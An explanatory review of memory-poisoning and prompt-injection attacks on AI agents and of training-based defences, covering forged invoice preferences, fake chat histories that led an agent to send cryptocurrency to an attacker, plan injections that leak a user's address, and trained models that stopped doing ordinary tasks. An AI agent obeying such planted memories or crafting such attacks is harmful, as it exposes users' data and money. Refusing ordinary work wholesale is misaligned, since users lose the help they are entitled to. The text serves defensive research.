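# Adversarial training against memory poisoning in AI agents: its cost and how far it transfers

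## How agent memory is poisoned and what adversarial training does

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can read email, browse websites or make payments for a user. Many agents also have a memory, which is text or records that the agent saves in one session and retrieves into the model's input in later ones. With memory, the user doesn't have to repeat preferences and the agent can reuse earlier work. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets content of their choosing into the agent's memory to change its later behaviour.

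Adversarial training is one possible defence. Developers attack the model, train it to respond safely to those attacks, and repeat. Critics doubt it because it takes a great deal of computing and attack data, and because a model that has learned to resist one sort of attack may still be vulnerable to another. Both objections are reasonable, but few experiments have involved training a model on poisoned memories. Much of the evidence comes from prompt injection, a related problem in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page, and the model obeys them as if the user had given them.

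### One email, many invoices

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a particular address, which belongs to the attacker. An agent without memory that acts on the email may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the model's input.

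The attack works only if the poison passes three stages: write, retrieve and act. First the agent, or the memory software attached to it, stores the false preference. Some systems keep the whole transcript of a session, while others have a language model extract facts or write a summary. Weeks later, the user asks the agent to bill a customer. A search component finds the stored records that most resemble the request and adds them to the model's input. The model reads the false preference along with the request and sends the attacker a copy of the bill.

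Yang and colleagues write this cycle as two equations, $c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$ and $M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$. Before session $t$, a retrieval function $\rho$ uses the user's request $x_t$ to pick some context $c_t$ out of the memory $M_{t-1}$ that the previous session left behind. After the session, an update function $U$ works the record of everything that happened, $\tau_t$, into a new memory $M_t$. The attacker's text enters once, inside something a tool returned, and the attacker does nothing further. The chance that one later request goes wrong is then a product:

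$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, directly affect whether an agent acts on a poisoned memory. They affect whether the agent saves the poison only if the model itself chooses what to save, and they have little effect on whether the agent retrieves it if retrieval uses an ordinary similarity search. An agent that saves whole transcripts will store the poison regardless of its training, so training can only help keep it from acting on the poison.

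### How attackers reach the store

Early attacks assumed that the attacker could write to the store directly. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, gave the attacker that access, plus knowledge of the embedder, the component that turns text into vectors for similarity search. The attack also needs a trigger, a short string that must appear in the user's request. Chen and colleagues searched for triggers that move any request containing them into an otherwise empty region of the vector space, where the poisoned records are the nearest neighbours. With less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, they report 82% success at retrieval and 63% end to end. (Their abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%. The 63% is the figure that counts attacks running through to the harmful action.)

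Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, describe MINJA, an attack that needs no direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory all users share. To make a medical agent confuse two patients, the attacker asks routine questions about the first and adds a claim that this patient's data is now stored under the second. The agent reasons from that claim and stores its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the questions, shortening the claim each time, until the memory holds innocent-looking questions paired with the wrong reasoning. Dong and colleagues sent 15 attack queries for each pair of terms they wanted the agent to confuse (10 on a quiz dataset). On average, 98.2% of these queries produced the intended record, and 76.8% of later test queries about the first term in the pair produced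 the wrong reasoning.

Papers in 2026 described attacks that, like the invoice email, no longer require the attacker to talk to the agent. Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, had a seller plant instructions in a product page. A shopping agent views the page, its memory keeps the transcript, and the instructions take effect days later on a different website. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls the earlier attacker models impractical because direct access to the memory store or the agent would require the user's credentials. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), the attacker can only publish a source and wait, without querying the agent or seeing its output. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, similarly use documents, web pages and code repositories to make an assistant store a fabricated fact about its user.

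High reported success rates can depend heavily on what else is in the memory store. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, reran MINJA on a medical-records agent with two attack queries per trial. When the store started empty, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves the goal, was 62% on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the store held a handful of legitimate records, including some about the same patient, the rates fell to about 7% and 0%. They seem to have fallen for different reasons. On GPT-4o-mini, the search mostly returned the legitimate records ahead of the poisoned ones. On Llama, the injection rate stayed near 100%, and Sunil and colleagues think the model followed the correct examples retrieved alongside the poisoned ones. Their experiment covers only one pair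 of patients, and Dong and colleagues got mixed results from a similar check. Raising the number of benign queries from 25 to 100 cut ASR from 69% to 31% on one medical dataset but left it above 80% on another and on a shopping task.

A low attack success rate (ASR) does not by itself show that training has taught a model to resist poisoning, because the poison may never have reached the model.

### Poisoned memory and poisoned training data

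"Poisoning" also refers to an older attack, in which someone corrupts the examples a model learns from. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) distinguishes this attack, which corrupts the model during training, from memory poisoning, which corrupts what the agent retrieves while it is running. Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so every copy of the model has the fault. Poisoned memory doesn't change the weights because, as Dong and colleagues point out, memory records serve only as examples in the model's input at the moment of use.

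Adversarial training therefore defends against an attack on stored text by changing the model's weights. An operator can delete the false invoice preference once they find it, but until then they need a model that behaves well even when it reads that record or any other poisoned one.

### The training objective

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

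$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of training cases, each with an input $x$ and a correct response $y$. The attacker's change to the input is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss $L$ increases as the model's response departs from the correct one. In the invoice example, $x$ would be the user's request and the retrieved memories, $y$ would be sending the invoice only to the customer, and $\delta$ would be the false preference, which an attacker inserts as text instead of adding as a number.

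The inner part, the max, holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed attack that does the most damage to the current model. The outer part, the min, is the training update, which holds that attack fixed and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on it. The search then runs again, because the attack that worked best before may no longer work on the changed model. Most of the compute in adversarial training goes to these repeated searches, which ordinary training doesn't include.

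Mądry and colleagues note that a low value of this objective amounts to a guarantee that no allowed attack will fool the model. The guarantee covers only the set $\mathcal{S}$, so it does not establish whether the defence transfers to attacks outside that set.

For images the inner search turned out to be manageable. A pixel is a number, so an attack can nudge it by a tiny amount, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to nudge every pixel at once. Mądry and colleagues restarted such a search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the runs ended at closely clustered loss values. A short search was apparently about as good as a long one. (The resulting networks were still far from perfect: against the strongest attacks tried, accuracy was over 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on small photographs.)

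Text offers no such nudges, since nothing lies halfway between two words. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, describe the search over text as a combinatorial problem with exponentially many solutions. For example, a string of 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about $10^{90}$ forms. Gradients can suggest which token to swap, but the search still has to test the swaps. Xhonneux and colleagues put one attack by a leading method of this kind at hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, and *MixAT* (2025) reports that training a fairly small model against such attacks takes over 100 GPU-hours. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) still lists the discrete nature of text as a significant computational obstacle.

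Xhonneux and colleagues trained models against attacks on the vectors that represent tokens internally. These vectors are continuous, like pixels, and the training needed 299 times less computation than the text-based method they compared it with. The models also became more resistant to attacks written in text. But those attacks were jailbreaks, in which the user tries to extract forbidden content, and the tests used only 40 harmful requests. *MixAT* describes the protection that such methods give against varied text attacks as limited. This is not very surprising, because a slightly shifted vector doesn't correspond to any email someone could send, and it is hard to see how shifting vectors would produce a new cover story.

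The cover stories create another obstacle, which more computing does not remove, because nobody can list them all in advance. Mądry and colleagues could define $\mathcal{S}$ by capping the change to each pixel, so that the altered picture still looked the same. There is no comparable cap for an email, which an attacker may write as a payment notice, a friendly reminder or the minutes of a meeting that never took place.

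Memory makes the search for an attack harder still, because the attacker's text must be written to memory and then retrieved before it reaches the model. The trigger in Chen and colleagues' AgentPoison attack affected both which records were retrieved and what the model did with them, and they found direct gradient optimisation too difficult. Instead, they used separate losses for retrieval, the harmful action and the trigger's readability, and searched token by token. They built that attack once, whereas adversarial training against poisoned memories would need a similar search at many points during training.

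Dong and colleagues briefly considered adversarial training as a defence against MINJA but rejected it. They argued that it would generalise and scale poorly because it needs large amounts of labelled attack data for each task and retraining for each type of attack. One of the two papers they cite on how demanding adversarial training is, by Xhonneux and colleagues, mainly presents a way to make it less demanding. Their argument may well be right, but they ran no experiment to test it, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent is trained on poisoned memories.

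### Training on fixed examples

Developers can avoid the search altogether. In fixed-example training they write the attacks in advance from templates and train on those, which replaces the inner maximum with an average over a list of $K$ prepared attacks:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y) \Big]$$

Training on a fixed list of attacks takes little more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't search for attacks that still work as the model changes. Xhonneux and colleagues make a similar distinction, setting aside training on previously generated attacks because it does not adapt to the worst case as training proceeds. Many developers work between these fixed and adaptive approaches, for instance by searching for attacks on one version of a model and using them to train the next.

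Either way, the target response must be chosen carefully, because a model can reach an ASR of zero by refusing every request. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the text-based method they compared against produced a model that often refused harmless requests, even though the method included an extra loss term to keep the model useful. Any ASR must therefore be reported alongside benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when there is no attack. Memory makes it harder to be both safe and useful, because a false preference about invoices looks much like a true one, and some users really do want copies sent to their accountant. A model that learned to disregard all stored instructions about invoices would be safe from the email but would lose much of the benefit of memory.

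### An invented example with two strategies

An injection strategy is the way an attack makes its instruction look worth following, whatever the exact wording. Suppose a developer tests the invoice agent against two strategies. In "false authority", the email is disguised as a notice from the company's payment system. In "false preference", the email mentions in passing that the user likes copies of invoices sent to a certain address. The developer trains the model on a thousand differently worded false-authority emails, then tests it on 100 new cases of each strategy, with one attempt per case. The figures are invented.

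| Injection strategy | ASR before training | ASR after training on false authority only |
|---|---|---|
| False authority | 60% | 4% |
| False preference | 50% | 47% |

The model learned more than the specific wordings it was trained on, because the false-authority emails in the test had wordings it had never seen. It may have learned to distrust urgent, official-sounding language, which the false-preference emails don't contain. A developer who tests only false-authority emails will report that the rate fell from 60% to 4% and may think the problem is nearly solved. An attacker who is free to choose will use false-preference emails, for which the rate fell only from 60% to 47%. The average of the two rates after training, 25.5%, is the right figure only for an attacker who is equally likely to use either strategy.

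False preference is a held-out attack in this example because the developer used it only for testing. Both tests are static, meaning the attacks were fixed before the test began. An adaptive attacker, who keeps revising the email in response to the trained agent's behavior, might push the 4% back up as well.

Zou and colleagues found a gap of this kind in models they tested without further training. They ran static attacks on about 280 pairs of tasks and counted a success whenever the agent performed the attacker's action at any step of the second task. GPT-5.2 did so in 1.8% of cases when the planted text combined familiar injection tricks, and in 22.3% when the text posed as an urgent system requirement. GPT-OSS-120B showed the reverse order, at 19.5% and 14.5%. The tests used constructed transcripts that already contained the attack, so the rates describe only the act stage. A model can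 therefore resist one strategy and be vulnerable to another, but the study did not test whether training on the second would close the gap. Success rates also varied within a single strategy. With a text designed to take effect when the agent was struggling, ASR on GPT-5-mini rose from 3.6% to 32.5% once the experimenters made clicks fail and garbled what the agent typed.

### What prompt-injection experiments can tell us about memory

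The invoice email is a prompt injection, and Zou and colleagues classify their own attack as a form of prompt injection. A model trained to treat instructions inside an email as content might never save the false preference. If the preference is saved anyway, the retrieved record becomes text in the input of the same trained model, which may follow or ignore it. Results on prompt injection are therefore decent evidence about memory poisoning, and there would be little reason to trust a training method against memory poisoning if it had failed against prompt injection.

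An agent that passes prompt-injection tests may still be vulnerable to memory poisoning. These tests usually cover one session and score whether the agent carries out the attacker's action in that session. An agent that refuses to forward an invoice but saves the request as a user preference would pass, even though its memory is now poisoned. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing prompt-injection mitigations have the same limitation because they work within a single session, whereas the poisoning and the harm may be weeks apart.

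Memory software may also summarise the email and drop any sign of where the claim came from, so the model receives a plain statement about its user instead of an instruction in a stranger's message. In a MINJA attack, the attacker enters the text as a user's query, and the stored record contains the agent's own reasoning. Training a model to reject instructions in emails and web pages doesn't specifically teach it to reject such a record.

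A stored record can influence the agent each time the agent retrieves it. Suppose a trained model obeys the false preference 5% of the time, and the agent retrieves it for each of the next 20 invoices. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one invoice goes to the attacker is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, although a single-session benchmark would measure a 5% failure rate for the same model.

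## CrAIBench: a model fine-tuned on poisoned memories

The best-known direct test of training against poisoned memory involves agents that handle cryptocurrency. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on tasks with false memories in the input, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. The researchers, most of them at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, first attacked a real agent framework, then built a benchmark, CrAIBench, to measure the vulnerability they had found.

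### False history in a shared memory

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that post on social media, trade tokens and send payments. An ElizaOS agent keeps its whole conversation history in one database, shared across users and platforms. When the agent acts, it adds parts of that history to the model's input.

Patlan and colleagues first tried an ordinary prompt injection. They replied to the agent on the social network X, asking it to send 0.001 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) to "my other account". The agent paid, first in test currency and then in real money. They then put tags around all outside content and told the model to treat tagged text as data, which stopped the attack. But the defence failed when the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. The researchers think the earlier transfer in the agent's history made the new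 request look normal.

An attacker can also supply a false conversation history. Patlan and colleagues sent a message on the chat platform Discord that contained invented exchanges in the format of ElizaOS's own records, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the entire message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent retrieved the invented exchanges and sent the money, again in test currency, to the attacker's address. ElizaOS stored the message automatically, so a better-trained model could have helped only at the act stage.

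### Why defensive prompts did less against memory injection

CrAIBench has 135 multi-step tasks with 564 attacks, and 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks. The benchmark uses no memory store or search. It pastes a passage into the model's input next to the user's request, labeled as a summary of past plans and actions retrieved for the current task. According to one such passage, the user's security policy requires every trade to begin with a sale of 5 ETH into a "safe account". Of the three stages, the benchmark assumes that writing and retrieval always succeed and measures only whether the agent acts.

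For comparison, Patlan and colleagues also tested prompt injection, placing the same core instructions in the output of the agent's tools. They wrapped the instructions in a note that named the user and the model and was presented as an important message. They ran both attacks under a default system prompt and under a "secure" one, which warns the agent about risky content in its memory and tool results. Both prompts also used markers to label retrieved text as data. The table gives ASR for the trading tasks. Each figure covers about 390 attacks, each attempted once.

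| Model | Prompt injection, default | Prompt injection, secure | Memory injection, default | Memory injection, secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.5% | 55.1% | 94.6% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 21.9% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75.1% | 11.6% | 78.7% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 73.9% | 56.9% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 gives the clearest comparison because prompt injection and memory injection worked about equally well on it under the default prompt. The secure prompt stopped most of the successful prompt injections but only a fifth of the successful memory injections. On GPT-4o-mini, the secure prompt did little against either attack.

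A third system prompt required the agent to ask for confirmation before any transaction. It lowered memory-injection ASR on GPT-4o's trading tasks to 43.9%, but the model completed only 11 of 78 ordinary tasks, down from 68. Presumably nobody in the benchmark could confirm the transactions, so these figures are weak evidence of how the prompt would work with a real user.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides the most relevant evidence on transfer. It almost never followed prompt injections, even under the default prompt, but it followed about three quarters of the memory injections. Its resistance to instructions in tool output did not carry over to similar instructions presented as its own memories.

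I would not put the whole gap down to memory, though.

 

The two attacks differ in format as well as source. In a transcript from Patlan and colleagues, the false memory appears in a message with the user's role, whereas prompt injections appear in tool output, which developers often train models to distrust. The wrapper around the prompt injections also comes from AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024, so newer models may have learned to recognise it. An agent that presented its memories as tool output might show a smaller gap.

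A newer experiment had a similar result with defensive prompts. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks optimised on undefended copies of a system and then run unchanged against defended ones. With a system prompt instructing it to distrust retrieved memories, the agent still used the poisoned ones in 53% to 61% of cases.

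### The training experiment

Since prompts did so little, Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model. They took 2,199 blockchain-related queries from APIGen, a public collection of function-calling tasks in which a model must choose the right tool and fill in its arguments. They extended these queries with memory injections and added 3,000 benign tasks. For each task, GPT-4o wrote a short line of reasoning for the smaller model to learn from.

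They tested the fine-tuned model on CrAIBench's 31 single-step tasks and their 121 associated memory injections. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 85.1% (103 of 121) | 1.7% (2 of 121) |
| Utility under attack | 44.6% (54 of 121) | 85.1% (103 of 121) |
| Benign utility | slightly lower | 87.1% (27 of 31) |

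Defensive prompts on the untrained model stopped only around 30% of the attacks and lowered its utility under attack.

Patlan and colleagues define utility under attack as the share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the user wanted without adversarial side effects. The figures before training don't fit that definition. Of the 121 cases, 103 counted as successful attacks and 54 as completions of the user's task, so at least 36 must have counted as both, perhaps because the agent made both the user's trade and the attacker's. The measure therefore seems to record whether the agent finished the user's task, regardless of side effects.

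After training this hardly matters, since only two attacks succeeded. The trained model failed the user's task in 14.9% of attacked cases and 12.9% of ordinary ones, so the attacks had little effect on how often it completed the task. It also didn't reach its low ASR by refusing tasks.

### How far the 1.7% can be trusted

With 2 successes in 121 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 5.8%. Even the upper bound is far below 85.1%, so chance can't explain the improvement. The remaining risk is less certain. Over 20 independent retrievals, as in the earlier invoice example, the chance of at least one success would be about 28% at a rate of 1.7% and about 70% at 5.8%.

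The interval also assumes that the 121 attacks are independent, which they are not. Eighty come from one environment with 16 tasks, or five attacks per task. Patlan and colleagues describe the trading injections as general-purpose texts meant to look plausible across many tasks, so the test may contain a handful of injections repeated with different requests. A model that had learned to reject those few would score very well.

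This was fixed-example training. Patlan and colleagues don't report how many injection strategies the training set contained, or whether they checked it for overlap with the test injections. The user requests came from a different collection, which is some evidence that the model learned more than particular tasks. But without a held-out strategy, the experiment can't show whether the model learned to resist false memories in general or only to recognize one style of them. The attacks also weren't revised in response to the trained model.

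The model may instead have learned to ignore its memory. Patlan and colleagues mention no training examples in which a true memory helped with the task, and the benign tasks they describe are ordinary function-calling queries. A model trained on such data could complete the single-step tasks and resist nearly every attack by disregarding anything labelled as memory. A test with true and false memories side by side would show whether it had done this, but the experiment didn't include one.

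The single-step tasks, which Patlan and colleagues designed for small models, are also easier to defend because each gives the agent few chances to go wrong. In a longer task, the agent reads tool results, makes several calls and may return to the false memory at any point. Patlan and colleagues didn't report results for the trained model on the 135 multi-step tasks.

The paper gives no training time, hardware or price. The training set is modest, at 5,199 examples. A couple of thousand attacked examples can evidently make a model much more resistant within one domain when the attacks are fixed. This weakens Dong and colleagues' objection about labelled data, but not their worry about generalisation.

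### Attacks on a web agent's plan

A follow-up study of web-browsing agents, *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025), suggests what a harder test might contain. One of the agents, Agent-E, has a planner that breaks the user's request into steps and a second component that carries them out in the browser. Agent-E keeps no history between sessions, so the researchers altered its stored plan within a session, an attack they call plan injection. They assumed that the attacker could already write to the plan.

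Success depended on how well the added steps fitted the task. In attacks meant to leak the user's private data, unrelated instructions never worked on Agent-E. Steps on the same topic as the task worked in 35.6% of cases, and "context-chained" steps, which lead gradually from the user's goal to the attacker's, worked in 53.3%. For example, the plan for a recipe search might go on to find restaurants serving the dish, look up the user's address to choose the nearest, and then send the address to the attacker's site.

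Attack success also depended on the kind of task. On-topic injections made Agent-E express the attacker's opinion in 94.7% of runs but give a wrong factual answer in only 18.7%. Each figure covers 15 examples, each run five times.

In a separate comparison, context-chained attacks succeeded despite defensive prompts 46% of the time on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use, an agent without a separate planner. The researchers suggest fine-tuning models to notice such manipulation, but they did not try it. If the training set in the cryptocurrency experiment consisted mostly of abrupt commands to change a recipient or a token, a context-chained memory would be a natural held-out attack for testing whether the training transfers.

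### Training the model that manages the memory

Most later defences do not change the agent's weights. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes dedicated work on defending memory as limited, and *MIND* (2026) is typical in optimising a separate filter for retrieved memories. The main exception is *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (October 2026), in which Zhao, Zhou and colleagues trained a memory manager, a small model that decides what to store and which retrieved records to pass to a larger model. They did not train the larger model, which answers the user. Their training therefore acts on the write stage and on the choice among retrieved records, while Patlan and colleagues trained only the act stage.

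Zhao and colleagues also addressed models that ignore their memory. A memory manager that stores nothing new is safe from poisoning, but it will still list the user's old city after they move. They built 400 training episodes around 41 turns of one conversation, inserting genuine changes, attacks and ordinary remarks. The attacks included injected instructions from five fixed templates and search results that asserted a false fact without any instruction. The episodes yielded 21,656 training examples.

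Their main measure, evidence-conditioned accuracy (ECA), counts an answer only if it is correct and the manager selected all the supporting evidence, none of it outdated or poisoned. They define ASR as the share of attacked cases in which the manager passes on a poisoned record, whether or not the final answer is wrong. This is a stricter test than CrAIBench's. With one memory system they compared, which passed on poison every time, the larger model still answered 66% of the questions correctly.

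The poisoning test used 47 questions with false passages planted among the search results. Results for the Qwen3-4B manager were as follows.

| Training data | ASR | ECA after genuine changes | ECA on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 9.0% | 40.6% |
| All, main run | 59.6% | 28.5% | 57.3% |
| All, mean of three runs | 50.4% | 26.1% | 58.2% |
| No attacks | 93.6% | 28.5% | 55.0% |
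| No false-fact episodes | 83.0% | 28.6% | 53.7% |
| No genuine changes | 38.3% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| A tenth of the data, mean of three runs | 39.7% | 20.0% | 58.7% |

The training helped without making the manager worse at ordinary memory work. It also helped on two other small models, where ASR fell from 61.7% to 19.1% and from 81.6% to 40.4%. The result is still much weaker than 1.7%, though the task was harder and used a different definition of success.

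The row without false-fact episodes is the most informative about transfer. The manager still trained on injected instructions and attack passages, but its ASR on planted falsehoods fell only to 83.0%. Most of the protection came from training examples similar to the test attack. The test's source is PoisonedRAG, a published method for planting false passages. Zhao and colleagues took no text from it, but they modeled some of their training attacks on it.

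More data of the same kind didn't help either. Training on a tenth of the examples gave a lower ASR than training on the full set, though the manager was then worse at following genuine changes. Leaving genuine changes out of the training data also seems to have lowered ASR. Training a manager to accept genuine changes apparently makes it accept somewhat more poison too, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 47 questions and results varied visibly between runs.

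The same tension is sharper with impersonation, the attack in either study that most resembles the false invoice preference. Zhao and colleagues took 78 changes to facts about a speaker and put each one in a tool result or someone else's message, worded as if the speaker had written it ("Note from Caroline: I moved to Lyon last week"). The untrained manager passed on the false record in 60.3% of cases and the trained one in 75.6%. When the speaker did report the change, training raised correct answers from 29.5% to 70.5%. Training made the manager more likely to update its memory whether or not the speaker had reported the change.

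Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on five benchmarks not used in training, but only one, based on AgentPoison, contained attacks. Even the untrained manager let almost none of that benchmark's poison through, so the test couldn't show whether resistance learned in training transfers. All their attacks were static.

Training took little computing. They used a single H100, a data-centre processor, for two passes over the data. From the longest example they report, the total can't exceed about 116 million tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to under $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, probably a few hours' work for one such processor. Writing and checking the examples with larger commercial models would have cost extra, but they don't say how much.

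Neither this experiment nor the cryptocurrency one included a search for stronger attacks as training went on. No published experiment appears to have done this with poisoned memories, so the cost of full adversarial training in this setting is still unknown.

### Training the search component

Related work in retrieval-augmented generation trains the retriever, the component that finds relevant text. In these systems, a model answers questions from a collection of documents, and an attacker who can add documents can plant false answers. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of this field by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), lists robust training of the retriever as one of two main kinds of defence at the retrieval stage.

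*RAGuard* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a retriever on synthetic poisoned documents containing fabricated facts, contradictions and misleading chains of reasoning, so that it ranks such documents lower. A second layer, which needs no training, has the model answer again with each retrieved document removed in turn. The paper limits its claims to factual questions and names testing against the published attacks PoisonedRAG and FlippedRAG as the most important next step. Until someone runs those tests, there is little reason to assume that the retriever would resist poisoned documents written by other people.

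It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to an agent's memory. A false statement about a well-known fact often contradicts other documents in the collection, and a retriever can learn from those contradictions. But a false memory that a user wants invoices copied to a certain address may be the only record on the subject, and if it were true, the retriever should return it.

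## Meta-SecAlign: training on fixed injection templates

The CrAIBench study trained its cryptocurrency model on attacks written in advance and never tested it against an attacker who adapts. The same kind of training is better documented for prompt injection. In 2024 and 2025, Sizhe Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and a changing group of co-authors published three successive defences, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign. All three train a model on fixed examples, and later researchers tested them with strong attacks. None of these experiments involved an agent with memory.

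### A separate place for untrusted text

A language model receives its instructions and the data it reads as one string of text, so text in the data can be mistaken for an instruction. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. Software puts the developer's instruction and the outside data between different markers, made of reserved tokens, and removes any copies of those markers from the data. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to obey instructions only in the instruction part. Meta-SecAlign uses message roles for the same purpose, putting trusted text in the usual "system" and "user" messages and everything else in a new role called "input".

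Researchers have combined markers with fine-tuning since at least 2022. That year, Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen wrapped user text in tags and fine-tuned three small GPT-3 models on tasks such as translation and grammar correction, with hostile commands mixed in. They describe the experiments in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025). Before training, attacks that tried to replace the model's task succeeded 18% to 31% of the time, and after training none did. The attacks came from a short fixed list, and the researchers acknowledge that later work found limits to such defences.

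StruQ's training set starts from an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. Chen and colleagues added an extra instruction to the data part of some examples and trained the model to give the original answer anyway. Hand-written attacks then succeeded less than 2% of the time, but attacks that search for effective wording succeeded more often. On a Llama model, the success rate of TAP, in which a second language model proposes and prunes injections, fell from 97% to 9%. The success rate of GCG, which uses the model's gradients to build a suffix of near-gibberish, fell only from 97% to 58%.

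### Preference training

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) attributes StruQ's weakness to its loss, $-\log p(y_w \mid x)$, which only rewards the model for the right response. A model can write a vast number of responses, so making the right one more likely does little to make a particular bad one less likely. SecAlign therefore trains the model on both the right response and a bad one.

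Meta-SecAlign's training examples need no human labelling. Suppose the user asks for a recipe and the data is the word "Omelette". The software picks another task at random from the collection, such as a question about the origins of yoga, and pastes it after "Omelette". The model is trained to prefer an omelette recipe ($y_w$) to an account of yoga ($y_l$). Nine tenths of the examples are pasted tasks like this one. The rest are "completion" attacks, which insert a fake answer to the user's request before the new task so that the original task looks finished.

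SecAlign trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method developers commonly use to fit models to human preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)}\right), \qquad \Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the whole input, including the injection, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model being trained gives response $y$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. $\Delta_w$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of the preferred response, and $\Delta_l$ measures the same change for the response to avoid. The loss falls as $\Delta_w$ grows relative to $\Delta_l$. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how far the model must move from the reference to reduce the loss.

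At the start the model and its reference are identical, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training leaves the recipe's log-probability alone and lowers that of the yoga answer by 20, $\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$ becomes $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ and the loss drops to about 0.13. Pushing further then earns little, which helps keep the model close to its old self. (The team later decided that this anchor was part of the problem, since the reference model obeys injections.)

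With the extra term, SecAlign lowered the average log-probability of the insecure response to about −300, compared with about −140 for StruQ. In the main test, hand-written attacks never succeeded against any of five SecAlign models. On the two models that companies had already tuned to follow instructions, the strongest of three optimised attacks succeeded 1% and 8% of the time with SecAlign, compared with 27% and 45% with StruQ. On SEP, a larger benchmark, a hand-written attack still succeeded against one of these two SecAlign models 3.6% to 11.0% of the time, depending on where in the data it was placed. Chen and colleagues concluded that the defence generalises well even to "unknown and yet-to-come attacks".

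SecAlign acknowledges that it omits the inner search of adversarial training. Instead, it uses a fixed recipe to prepare every attacked example before training begins. Searching with GCG takes over half an hour per example, and SecAlign estimates that doing this during training would take thousands of GPU-hours even on a toy dataset. Its preference training on a 7-billion-parameter model took eight GPU-hours.

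### What the model learned from injections at the end

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the SecAlign recipe to a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and tested it on AgentDojo, where an agent uses tools to carry out office, banking and travel tasks. The attack success rate was 0%, but benign utility fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

SecAlign always put the injected task at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, a system message full of instructions comes first and the user's request comes last, so the model ignored the user's request. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty message.

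Meta-SecAlign puts half the pasted tasks at the beginning of the data instead. With the rest of the new recipe in place, this one change raised AgentDojo utility from 15.5% to 84.5%, while ASR rose from 0% to 1.9%. (The result is above the undefended model's 59.8% because training also happened to cure that model of looping and of failing to call tools. Other models lost a point or two.)

The other change is that Meta-SecAlign has the undefended model write both training answers, $y_w$ from the clean input and $y_l$ from the injected task alone. SecAlign took them from an old dataset. Using better answers from a stronger model, GPT-5, made security worse, with an ASR of 36.2% on the SEP benchmark against 4.0% with the model's own answers. Chen and colleagues think that training on another model's answers diverts training toward copying that model's style.

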